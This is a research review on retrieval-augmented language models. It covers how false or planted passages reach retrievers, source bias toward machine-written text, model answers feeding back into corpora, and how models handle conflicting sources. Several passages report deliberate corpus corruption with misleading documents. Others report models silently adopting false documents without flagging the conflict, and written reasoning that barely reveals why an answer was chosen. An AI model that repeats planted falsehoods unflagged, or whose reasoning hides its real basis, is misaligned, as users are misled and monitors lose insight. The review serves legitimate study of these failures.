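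Suppose that Wikipedia contained a false passage for 4.0% of questions, the rate at which it contradicts the answers in AmbigQA. If DPR put those passages in its top ten as often as it did the accidental documents (63%), it would retrieve a false passage for about 2.5% of questions. The 4.0% and 63% are only rough substitutes for the real rates. A contradiction doesn't establish whether Wikipedia or the answer is wrong, and GPT-3.5 was given the question when it wrote the accidental documents, so they probably matched it better than an ordinary error would. For example, the mistake about Costa's age is in an article about Niemeyer, and a search for Costa's age might well return Costa's own article first.

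The web text in MassiveDS did not lower the Natural Questions score, which also suggests that ordinary text does less harm than planted text. The web text must have contained errors, but either few of them concerned the test questions or better passages outranked them.

The 63% figure does not strictly measure exposure to falsehoods, because some of the accidental documents were correct and the researchers did not count the false ones. This may explain why scores did not fall most where accidental documents were retrieved most often. FiD read 100 passages per question, which included an accidental document for 93% of the Wikipedia questions but only 49% of the news questions, yet its score fell further on the news questions. Dividing the relative loss in score by the share of questions affected gives about 5% for Wikipedia and 30% for news.

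Pan and colleagues offer two reasons for the larger loss on news. GPT-3.5 had probably learned less about the news than about the contents of Wikipedia, so more of the news documents it wrote would have been false. The news corpus also contained less true evidence to compete with them. DPR's top 100 passages included one with the correct answer for 58% of the news questions, compared with 83% of the Wikipedia questions. The three deliberate conditions support the second reason, because this system still lost more on news in each of them even though the documents backed a false answer on both question sets. Falsehoods therefore seem to do most harm where the corpus contains little about a question. However, both DPR and FiD had been trained on Natural Questions, which may also have made them more reliable on the Wikipedia questions.

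*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports smaller effects from a later test of deliberate corruption. Misleading documents took 19% to 24% of BM25's top ten places when they made up at least half of the candidates, and answer accuracy fell from 68% to 66%. A ranker built on a language model kept nearly all the misleading documents out of the top ten.

### Whether retrievers favour machine-written text

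People now publish a great deal of text written by language models, and some of it contains the kind of mistake GPT-3.5 made about Fauci. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, found that many retrievers rank machine-written text above human writing on the same subject, a preference they named source bias. This bias would make such mistakes reach readers more often.

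Researchers had Llama 2, an open language model, rewrite every document in two collections: SciFact, with about 5,000 scientific abstracts, and a set of about 110,000 Wikipedia documents from Natural Questions. They did not give Llama 2 the test queries, so it could not tailor the text to them. In a sample of 50 cases from each collection, human judges almost always rated the original and the rewrite equally relevant. The researchers then put both versions in one corpus and recorded which one the retriever ranked higher.

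Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, repeated the experiment with retrievers at different stages of training. The table combines results from the two studies and gives the percentage of queries for which the top result was the human-written or machine-written version of the relevant document. "Labels" means training on queries paired with passages that people marked as relevant.

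| Retriever | SciFact: human | SciFact: machine | Natural Questions: human | Natural Questions: machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 26.7 | 21.0 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| Contriever, before labels | 27.7 | 22.7 | 23.5 | 19.6 |
| Contriever, after labels | 24.0 | 31.0 | 25.9 | 32.5 |
| E5, before labels | 5.3 | 20.3 | 33.2 | 19.7 |
| E5, after labels | 26.0 | 32.7 | 26.1 | 35.1 |

All four neural retrievers in the original study tended to rank machine-written text above the human-written versions, while BM25 tended to do the opposite. Reranking strengthened the bias towards machine-written text. After the neural reranker monoT5 reordered BM25's results on SciFact, the machine-written version came first for 39.7% of queries and the human version for 19.7%.

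Dai and colleagues suspected that the bias toward machine-written text was inherent, since neural retrievers and large language models have similar architectures and learn from text in similar ways. Xion and Nejdl dispute this, pointing out that all four retrievers had trained on MS MARCO, a large set of web queries with relevance labels. The retrievers they tested had no consistent preference before such training but favoured machine-written text afterwards.

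Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, using 13 retrievers and 14 datasets from *Cocktail* (2024), a benchmark that pairs human passages with machine-written versions. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels each favoured machine-written text on every dataset, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. The other eight had mixed preferences.

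Both studies describe the training as consistently shifting retrievers towards machine-written text, but some of their results show the opposite shift. E5's preference for machine-written text on SciFact was weaker after the training than before it. In the study by Huang and colleagues, Contriever strongly favoured machine-written text on HotpotQA before the training and had almost no preference afterwards. Relevance labels seem to produce a moderate preference for machine-written text, whether the retriever's initial preference was stronger or weaker than that.

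Huang and colleagues explain how training on relevance labels could produce this preference. In MS MARCO, the passages marked as relevant have lower perplexity than the rest of the collection and use slightly rarer words. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways. A retriever trained to separate relevant passages from the rest can learn to use these features as a shortcut, and it then ranks machine-written text higher.

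Researchers disagree about how much perplexity itself affects retrieval. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) used instrumental variables, a statistical method for separating causes from correlations, and concluded that retrievers treat low perplexity as a sign of relevance. Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the retrievers' own encoders and found that it predicted relevance barely better than chance. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.02 to −0.03 between perplexity and retrieval scores across 57.6 million query-document pairs. A correlation of −0.03 accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in scores, so other features of machine-written text probably matter more.

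Whether BM25 ranks human or machine-written text higher depends on who writes the query. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested BM25 and three other word-matching methods. These ranked human documents higher when people had written the queries, and machine-written documents higher when GPT-4 had rephrased the queries, because the wording of each type of query was closer to that of the matching type of document. In systems that search repeatedly, the language model writes the queries, so BM25 may rank machine-written text higher.

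The rewriting experiments preserve each document's meaning, so they show a preference for a writing style, not for false statements. Source bias increases exposure to falsehoods only if machine-written text is false more often than the human text it displaces. Yu and colleagues found the opposite for one kind of machine-written text. They took ten web pages from Google for each of 1,000 queries and had a small language model combine them into new articles. A stronger model judged 67% of the new articles correct, compared with 52% of the original pages.

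As the researchers added these articles, the articles' share of the candidates rose to 67% and their share of BM25's top ten rose to 81%. Answer accuracy fell only slightly, from 68.2% to 67.7%. The two shares are much closer than in the experiment by Pan and colleagues, where they were 0.02% and 63%, because all the candidates here concerned the same query. Exposure depends mainly on the articles' share of the candidate passages for a question, and their share of the whole corpus is a poor guide to that.

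### Machine-written answers that return to the corpus

If people publish a model's answers and a retriever indexes them, the model may later retrieve its own mistakes. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*, simulated this with 200 questions from each of four question sets. They first added five machine-written documents per question to a corpus of human-written text. In each of ten rounds, five language models then answered the questions from retrieved passages, and the researchers added those answers to the corpus.

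At the start, the machine-written documents made up 20% to 58% of BM25's top five results, depending on the question set, and 81% to 86% of the top five from BGE, a neural retriever. After ten rounds, human text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results on every question set. This is partly due to the design, which added five documents per question each round, or about 50 in total, enough to fill the list.

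The first batch of machine-written documents usually improved retrieval. With BM25 on TriviaQA, the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five results rose from 62.5% to 82.0%. But from the first round to the last, this share fell by an average of 21.4% on Natural Questions and 19.4% on PopQA. The models' own accuracy stayed about the same.

Chen and colleagues explain the difference by which questions lost their correct passages. For questions that the models answered wrongly, the top five results often included a correct passage in early rounds but almost never did by the tenth. For questions that the models answered correctly, almost all contexts still contained the answer. The loop had removed correct passages mainly where the models were already wrong, so the number of errors did not grow. But the errors became harder to correct, and in later rounds fewer than 1% of questions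 changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

This result depends on each mistake being retrieved only for the question that produced it. In a real corpus, a false statement in one published answer could be retrieved for a different question, which the simulation was not designed to measure. The simulation also used older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and a model that makes fewer mistakes would add fewer to the corpus.

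Druck and Smith (2026), who both work at the marketing firm Graphite, ran similar simulations in *RAG Collapse* with newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They turned a model's answers into articles and gave the model those articles as sources in later rounds. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time.

One question was who the best current streamers are on Twitch, a video platform. At first, GPT-5.2 gave ten different answers in ten attempts. After five rounds, all ten answers named the same people. One streamer who had appeared in half of the original answers was in all ten final answers, and another who had appeared often was in none. The answers did not narrow this way in a control without the model's own articles.

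A single source written by the model itself could be enough to start the process, because the models cited their own text more often than other sources, even those of similar quality. The prompts did not say who had written each source. When models are told, they may favour human authors instead, according to *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*.

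Druck and Smith left out factual questions because answers to those should agree. They measured a loss of variety, and a list of streamers that a model keeps repeating is not necessarily false. The same process could make a model keep repeating a false answer that it happened to give early, but they did not test this. Their simulations also added no new human-written text, which in a real corpus would keep competing with the model's articles for retrieval.

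## When a model repeats a false passage

Given a false passage, a reader model may repeat the falsehood, keep the answer it learned in training, or give a third answer. Two of the best-known studies of adoption, the rate at which readers repeat the falsehood, seem to contradict each other.

### Swapped names and fluent passages

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions with their gold passages and replaced the answer in each passage with another name of the same kind. One question was whom the United States fought in the First World War. In the altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917, but the reader model still answered "Germany".

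The reader was T5, a text-generating model that the researchers had trained further on question answering. They counted only questions that it answered correctly from the original passage. A reader trained on Natural Questions kept the original answer on up to 20% of altered passages, depending on the test set. One trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, did so on up to 75%. The study's main measure is the memorisation ratio:

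$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer, and *p*ₛ is the share on which it gives the substitute. The ratio leaves out any other answers, which were common. A low ratio is also ambiguous if researchers do not first check what the model knows, because, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out, the model may never have known the original answer.

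Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found far less resistance. They had ChatGPT write a whole passage supporting an answer that contradicted the model's own, rather than swapping a name. One such passage described Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and mentioned the royal palace there and the government's official website. When the prompt contained two such passages and no others, the memorisation ratio on PopQA was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4.

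In the same study's name-swapping test, the models mostly kept their own answers. Given a sentence in which London was the capital of the USA and home to the Washington Monument, ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." The models were the same in both tests, so the difference must come from the passages. Xie and colleagues attribute it to coherence, because a passage with one changed name still contains many clues to the original answer. Larger models kept their answers more often than smaller ones from the same family, perhaps because they are better at noticing such clues.

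The resistance that Longpre and colleagues found was mostly to passages that contradicted answers the reader had recently learned. For the Natural Questions reader, the memorisation ratio was 29.5% on questions from its own training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in that set, and only 1.5% on new questions with unfamiliar answers. On questions with familiar answers, the ratio also rose with model size, from below 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. Poor retrieval during training also increased resistance, presumably because a reader that often sees useless passages learns to ignore them.

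The results of Xie and colleagues include accepted corrections as well as adopted falsehoods. Without any passage, ChatGPT answered 44.4% of the PopQA questions wrongly. For those questions the contradicting passage supported the correct answer, so a model that changed its answer was accepting a correction. For example, one parametric answer named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, and the contradicting passage correctly named Otto Preminger.

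### ClashEval

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) distinguished false documents from ones that correct the model. Its questions were generated from drug information pages, news stories, Olympic records, and Wikipedia articles about dates, names and places. The paper reports 1,294 questions, but the six sets it lists add up to 1,278. Each model answered every question first without a document, then with a document in which the correct answer had been either kept or changed.

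The changes ranged from subtle to absurd. The researchers multiplied doses, times and other numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. They replaced names with slightly wrong, invented or comical ones. Bob Green, for example, could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface. The table gives percentages of the cases in which only the model or only the document was right.

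| Model | Only the model right: followed document | Only the model right: kept own answer | Only the model right: gave a third answer | Only the document right: followed document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 10.2 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 16.3 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 12.2 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3 | 52.9 | 20.8 | 26.3 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 6.5 | 90.3 |
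| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 13.7 | 84.1 |

The first column shows how often each model adopted the false answer on questions it could already answer. GPT-4o gave up a correct answer for a false one about twice as often as Claude Opus, although the two models accepted true corrections equally often.

Wu and colleagues also report a "context bias" of 30.4% for GPT-4o and 15.7% for Claude Opus. For every model, this figure is half the rate in the first column, apparently because they divided the same errors by twice as many cases, including cases where the document was right. The two sets of figures are therefore not comparable.

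One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for treating agitation in adults. The source document gave 30 mg. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg, which was wrong by that standard, so the example does not count towards the 60.8%. It does show how the model's response changed with the size of the error:

| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
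| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (unaltered) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

GPT-4o rejected the most extreme doses and gave its own answer of 20 mg instead, but it accepted 45 mg, which is 50% above the stated maximum. Closeness to its own answer does not explain the choice, since it rejected 12 mg, which is closer to 20 mg. The 45 mg error could matter more to a patient than the 300 mg one, because the model repeated it and a person might not notice it either.

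Across the whole dataset, the model followed the document less often when the altered value was further from the truth and when the model was more confident in its own answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability the model gave to the tokens of that answer. For every ten-point rise in this probability, the rate of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

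These rates do not transfer directly to a live system. Wu and colleagues tested far more errors than an ordinary corpus would contain, and many were deliberately silly. In a separate run, adding four related documents to the prompt lowered the rate at which GPT-4o adopted the errors from 58.2% to 38.3%. Some of the items are also faulty. One gives the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating as 49.45 seconds, which would require a speed of more than 700 kilometres per hour.

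### A single false sentence

Newer models do not resist a lone false statement any better. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 PopQA questions, split into three equal groups by the subject's Wikipedia page views. Each false statement gave a wrong answer of the right kind, such as the wrong director for a film.

In the simplest condition, the prompt contained only the false sentence and the question. In another, the conversation included the model's own earlier answer, followed by a message saying that a new source contradicted it. In a third, run on 100 of the questions, the prompt included a warning that the document might contain errors and an instruction for the model to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often, in percent, each model followed the false sentence.

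| Model | Correct without a document | Sentence alone | After own answer, all subjects | After own answer, least viewed | After own answer, most viewed | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 97.6 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
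| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1 | 84.7 | 72.5 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

A subject's fame barely affected the first three models when the false sentence stood alone, but it mattered once the model had stated its own answer. GPT-5.5 then followed the false sentence on 94.6% of questions about little-known subjects and 71.0% of those about famous ones. (The paper's discussion gives the 94.6% for famous facts, which contradicts its own results.) DeepSeek's rate after stating an answer is low partly because it gave neither answer in 25.5% of cases.

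The model's earlier answer helped only if it appeared as its own turn in the conversation. When the prompt just restated that answer, GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time. A typical retrieval system gives the model the passage before it has answered, so the condition with the false sentence alone is the closest match. A search agent that drafts an answer before searching may behave more like the condition in which the model had already answered.

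Jeripity Venkata did not exclude questions that the models could not answer, which made up between 38% and 60% of the total (first column). A model that follows a false sentence on such a question is not abandoning a correct answer. For the three commercial models, however, leaving out these questions would change little. GPT-5.5 answered 279 of the 450 questions correctly on its own and failed to follow the lone false sentence only seven times. Even if all seven were among those 279, it still adopted the falsehood on 97.5% of them. The same calculation gives at least 98.3% for Claude and 94.7% for Gemini, but a lower limit of only about 69% for Llama.

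ClashEval's false documents included absurd ones, while most of the sentences here were plausible, so the results don't show that models became more likely to adopt false claims between 2024 and 2026. The prompt here also gave no source for the sentence and no hint that it might be wrong, so a model could reasonably have treated it as a premise of the question. Most of the questions were about films, books and music, and adoption may differ in other subjects.

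Instructions had the largest effect. When the prompt instructed the models to answer only from the document, every model followed the false sentence every time. When it instructed them to use their own knowledge, the three commercial models followed the false sentence in 6% to 12% of cases, although it was still in their input. These models could evidently recall a competing answer but had used the false sentence by default. Llama and DeepSeek followed the instruction much less reliably.

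### Adopting a falsehood without mentioning it

These figures count only which answer a model chose, but a model can also tell the user that the document conflicts with its own knowledge. *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) measured how often five models did so: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It used only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document, so a model that repeated the falsehood was abandoning a correct answer it usually gave on its own.

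A language model wrote convincing documents that each supported a wrong answer to an MMLU-Pro question on health, psychology or economics. One question described a man with a stab wound to the chest, swollen neck veins and inaudible heart sounds. The correct next step was to drain fluid from around the heart. The false document recommended draining the chest cavity instead, and explained away the normal breath sounds that count against this treatment.

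In the first experiment, the models received a document, chose an answer and wrote a justification of two to four sentences. The questions included new ones and items from two existing benchmarks, ConflictQA and FaithEval. The models usually chose the document's answer on every set except FaithEval. Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the responses flagged it.

Luo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. In *silent adoption*, the usual pattern, the model follows the false document without mentioning any conflict. In *flagged adoption*, which was most visible in Gemini and Qwen, the model points out the conflict but still gives the document's answer, so a user has some chance of catching the error.

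Every model kept its correct answer much more often when it flagged the conflict. This does not show that prompting models to look for conflicts would help them keep correct answers, because an obviously false document could make a model more likely both to flag the conflict and to keep its answer.

FaithEval's documents contradict common knowledge, so models reject them easily. The psychology documents misled the models most often, and the models flagged them least. A benchmark built from crude falsehoods therefore understates the risk from plausible ones, as do tests that use swapped names or ClashEval's comical names. Errors in a real corpus are often plausible, like the numbers that are off by one among Wikipedia's contradictions.

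The second experiment used 86 questions and more realistic tasks. Luo and colleagues gave the model the false document and asked it to use the document in a piece of writing. For the stab wound, this was either personal study notes or a hospital's trauma protocol. They then compared the responses to high-stakes requests with ratings of how plausible each document was. From the least to the most plausible documents, the share of responses that flagged the conflict fell from nearly all to about 25%, while the share that completed the task rose from about 80% to nearly all.

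The five models tested also rated the documents' plausibility, so the trend partly reflects agreement among models about what looks wrong. A medical expert might rank the documents differently. A language model also judged whether each response had flagged a conflict. Responses occasionally flagged a conflict even in a control with documents written to support the correct answer, so a few of the flags may concern incidental errors in the text.

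A model can complete the task without adopting the falsehood if it corrects the claim. GPT-5.4 tended to do this, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused. Only these two models completed fewer tasks when the stakes were high. The other three put the false advice into an official document about as often as into private notes.

### Whether the written reasoning explains the choice

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. In the multiple-choice experiment, Gemini and the two open models, Qwen and DeepSeek, mentioned the conflict more often in this reasoning than in the justification shown to the user, while Claude mentioned it more often in the justification. Many chat interfaces hide the reasoning by default, so users would not see a warning that appears only there.

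A model's reasoning may also fail to show why it chose one answer over the other. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight model configurations false statements about 200 PopQA subjects under different instructions. In 71 cases, the same model gave opposite answers to the same question. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and then used text vectors to measure how similar the two pieces of reasoning were. The average similarity was 0.784, compared with 0.817 when both answers agreed and 0.140 for reasoning about unrelated questions.

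In one case, Tsutomu Seki was falsely described as a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice noted that Seki was an amateur astronomer who co-discovered a comet in 1965 and taught guitar. It then accepted the false occupation one time, supposing that there might be another man of the same name, and rejected it the other time.

The similarity score is only limited evidence that the reasoning stays the same. Two texts about the same person will score highly even if their conclusions differ, because reversing one judgement changes few words. Still, in the Seki example, a monitor could use little of the text to predict the answer.

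The models' stated confidence was slightly more informative. For little-known subjects, a model was more likely to follow the false statement when its confidence rating was lower. But the correlation between the rating and whether the model had known the fact was only 0.134, accounting for about 2% of the variation. Models can also invent support for a falsehood as they reason. When a document said The Hague was in Douglas County, Llama 4 Maverick wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska. According to Jeripity Venkata, there is no such village.

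### How the two answers compete inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current position, and a *feed-forward network*, which processes each position separately. Earlier research suggests that feed-forward networks partly store facts. When the text mentions France, for example, they add information associated with France to the model's internal state.

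Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and the passage says it is Néma. On the proposed account, some attention heads copy "Néma" from the passage, while the feed-forward networks and other heads supply "Paris". Both contribute to the prediction of the next token, and the stronger contribution determines the answer.

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) reports that the conflict between a model's stored knowledge and a passage arises in the later layers, where "memory heads" and "context heads" deliver inconsistent information. To test whether heads cause the model to copy from a passage, rather than just being active when it does, the researchers disabled selected heads and checked whether the answers changed. Removing some heads increased the models' use of stored knowledge by 44.0%, and removing others increased their use of the passage by 38.5%. A later method, in *Taming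 Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025), uses a small set of examples to choose heads, then strengthens the output of some and weakens that of others instead of removing them.

These interventions are good evidence that particular heads influence the choice, but the full mechanism is more complicated than a contest between copying and recall. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) finds that when the rest of the prompt is ordinary prose, a false statement often has less effect directly before the question than it does earlier in the prompt. Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, gave the false answer 40.7% of the time when the statement came last, and 92.5% when other text separated it from the question. If copying heads simply favoured recent text, the statement should have had the most effect when it came last.

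The time a model takes to recognise a subject may also affect whether it follows a passage. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) studied models that process both text and images. These models tended to follow the prompt when the subject was named in text, but relied on stored knowledge when it was shown in a picture. The researchers explain that the models take longer to recognise a subject in a picture, which prevents them from suppressing their usual recall of facts. On this account, a model that follows a passage has to suppress what it remembers as well as copy what it reads.

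A model's stored knowledge can also affect how well it reads a passage, even when that knowledge doesn't supply the answer. In *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026), annotators prepared 100 Wikipedia excerpts so that software could replace the real people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, all nine models tested did worse on the invented versions. The largest drop for any one type of question was 15.7 points. But when the models failed, they rarely gave the real-world answer. Familiar names seem to make a text easier to reason about, so a model that does badly on an altered passage is not necessarily answering from memory.

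### When following the passage is the right response

The studies differ on which behaviour counts as an error. Longpre and colleagues treat "Taiwan" as the correct answer to the altered question about the First World War, because they think a reader model should report what its passage states. Wu and colleagues count it as a failure when a model follows an altered document. However, their standard prompt included the instruction "Use the following pieces of retrieved context to answer the question," so GPT-4o was partly doing as instructed when it repeated the false values.

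Users often want the model to follow the passage over what it learned in training. A company's assistant should report the current expenses policy even if the model learned a different one, and a model asked about a novel should answer from the novel. When Lewis and colleagues gave RAG a newer copy of Wikipedia, it could name the new leaders only because it followed the corpus. Xie and colleagues call this receptiveness to retrieved text "a two-sided coin".

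ClashEval's figures make it possible to estimate when following the document pays off. Let *a* be the share of questions that the model answers correctly on its own, and *f* the share of documents that are false. GPT-4o lost its correct answer in 67.3% of cases with a false document, counting third answers, and accepted a true correction in 90.3%. If nothing else changes, retrieval raises accuracy as long as

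$$0.903\,(1-a)(1-f) \;>\; 0.673\,a f$$

GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the questions correctly without a document. Given that baseline, retrieval would improve its accuracy as long as fewer than about 60% of the documents were false. For a model that already knew 90% of the answers but was equally easy to sway, the limit would be about 13%. Deferring to documents is therefore most useful on subjects the model knows little about, such as recent news, where GPT-4o scored 8.8% without a document and 97.1% with a correct one. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which is wrong for questions about drug doses.

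Some methods that make a model more resistant to false documents also make it reject true corrections. Wu and colleagues tried keeping GPT-4o's original answer whenever the model was relatively more confident in it than in the answer it gave with the document. Counted over all cases, as in their "context bias" figures, the share in which GPT-4o wrongly followed the document fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, while the share in which it wrongly kept its own answer rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. Overall accuracy improved from 61.5% to 75.4%, but half of the test cases contained a false document. With a mostly accurate corpus, the method could cause more errors than it prevents.

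Training can instead make a model rely more on the passage than on its memory. Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped names to T5's training data, with the substituted name as the correct answer. The memorisation ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. With unaltered passages, the model scored 7.1 points higher on new questions with unfamiliar answers, but the same training would leave it with almost no resistance to a false passage.

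Some models, however, are better than others at telling falsehoods from corrections. Claude Opus adopted half as many falsehoods as GPT-4o but accepted just as many corrections. It is unknown whether models told to use their own knowledge still accept corrections, because Jeripity Venkata tested that instruction only with false sentences.

A model can also report what the document states and add that this conflicts with other knowledge, without choosing between them. Luo and colleagues count this flagged adoption as a failure to resolve the conflict, and it is one for a patient who needs a single correct dose. But if someone asked what the document contains, the response answers the question and gives them a reason to check the document's claim.

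## When passages contradict each other or are out of date

A retriever usually returns several passages, and these sometimes conflict, meaning that they support different answers to the same question. The reader then has to choose among the passages, as well as between them and its parametric knowledge. The right choice depends on why the passages differ.

### Four causes of conflict

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, collected 458 search queries and the top nine or so Google results for each. Annotators with linguistic training labelled the cause of any conflict between the results. They found no conflict for 161 queries and sorted the rest into four groups.

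| Cause | Queries | Example | What the passages state | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question has several correct answers | 115 | What is the meaning of CI in police? | "Confidential informant" or "circle inspector" | Gives both meanings without presenting them as a dispute |
| Opinions or research findings differ | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | Small studies report weight loss and lower insulin needs, but other sources advise against it | Describes the disagreement neutrally |
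| The fact changed | 62 | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | 35, 37 or 38 | Gives the latest figure and may mention that others are older |
| A passage is false | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | 4 April 2017 or 30 May 2017 (the date of the last episode) | Gives 4 April and ignores the other date |

Short excerpts can make sources seem to contradict each other when they don't. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", Google's snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but in the full articles these dates referred to different events in the company's history, such as the release of its first cars. A system that splits documents into small passages can create the same false impression.

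The counts do not measure how common each cause is on the web, because Cattan and colleagues drew their queries from datasets known for particular kinds of conflict. The researchers suggest that false passages were rare because search engines rank misleading pages lower.

### Whether models recognise the cause

A model can include the right answer and still handle conflicting passages badly. In the *Prison Break* example, one response gave 4 April as the premiere date and then added that the season "was released on May 30". Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, included the correct answer for 90.8% of the questions with a single correct answer, but it responded in the expected way to only 68.3% of all queries. It did worst on differing opinions (36.2%), where models tended to present only one side or heavily favour one. When the passages agreed or some were simply out of date, it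 often expressed unjustified doubt.

Telling the models the cause of the conflict raised their scores by 24 points on average, but the size of this gain depends on the scoring. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, repeated the test on 406 of the queries. The language model that judged the answers was more lenient in the repeat, so Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning improved from 87.9% to 95.3%, compared with 65.7% to 88.0% in the original study.

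A live system has to identify the cause of a conflict itself. In the repeat, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified it correctly for 61.3% of queries and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash for 70.0%. The dataset had too few false passages for a proper test, so Khatri and colleagues took 96 queries whose results agreed and rewrote one result for each to support a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash reported misinformation for 52.1% of the altered sets and 3.1% of the originals. It reported no conflict for 28.1% of the altered sets.

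Contradictions that arise naturally are also difficult for models. *WikiContradict* (2024) tested models on 253 cases built from contradictions that Wikipedia's editors had identified, and the models often failed to recognise the contradictions or handle them correctly.

### What tips the reader

*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) is an early study of how a reader model chooses between conflicting passages. The researchers gave the model, FiD, 100 Wikipedia passages per question. For Natural Questions, about 17 of the 100 contained the correct answer. For questions that FiD had answered correctly, they replaced the answer in some of the passages that contained it with a random one of the same type, such as another person or date.

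When researchers altered half of the passages at random, FiD gave the original answer to 52% of the questions and the substitute to 25%. They concluded that the model used its parametric knowledge to break ties. Part of this preference may be due to the substitutes being random, because FiD favoured the original less when they used realistic alternatives, such as an answer that had been correct at another time.

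Rank mattered more than the number of passages. Altering the highest-ranked quarter of the passages changed about 30% of the answers, compared with 8% for a random quarter. In another test, the researchers left the original answer in only the three passages that most influenced FiD, as measured by its attention scores. FiD still gave the original answer 69% of the time, although about 14 other passages supported the substitute.

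When half of the passages were altered to create a conflict, the probability FiD gave to the correct answer fell in only about half of the cases, so a developer could not detect conflicts by looking for low confidence.

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied what makes a model favor one of two conflicting passages. They collected web pages on contentious questions such as "is aspartame linked to cancer" and gave a model pairs of paragraphs, one supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", in both orders. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supported.

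A paragraph's closeness to the question had the clearest effect on its win rate. Adding an opening sentence stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a more objective style had little effect or lowered it. In every model except GPT-4, the win rate also rose strongly with the similarity between the vectors of the question and the paragraph. Retrievers rank passages by the same similarity, so a false passage that closely matches the question is more likely both to be retrieved and to win.

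The models in that study date from 2023, and they had little information beyond the text itself. The prompt left out web addresses and publication dates, restricted the models to the text, and required a yes or no answer.

Models take the source of a claim into account when it is given. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, and attributed facts to invented sources. Every model preferred a fact with a source to one without. Eleven of the 13 favored both government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But repeating the claim from the less favored source could reverse the preference.

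Passage order has a smaller effect on some recent models. When Khatri and colleagues shuffled the search results, Gemini 3.8 Flash changed its answer about the conflict's cause for 9.4% of queries, compared with 3.4% when they reran the same prompt.

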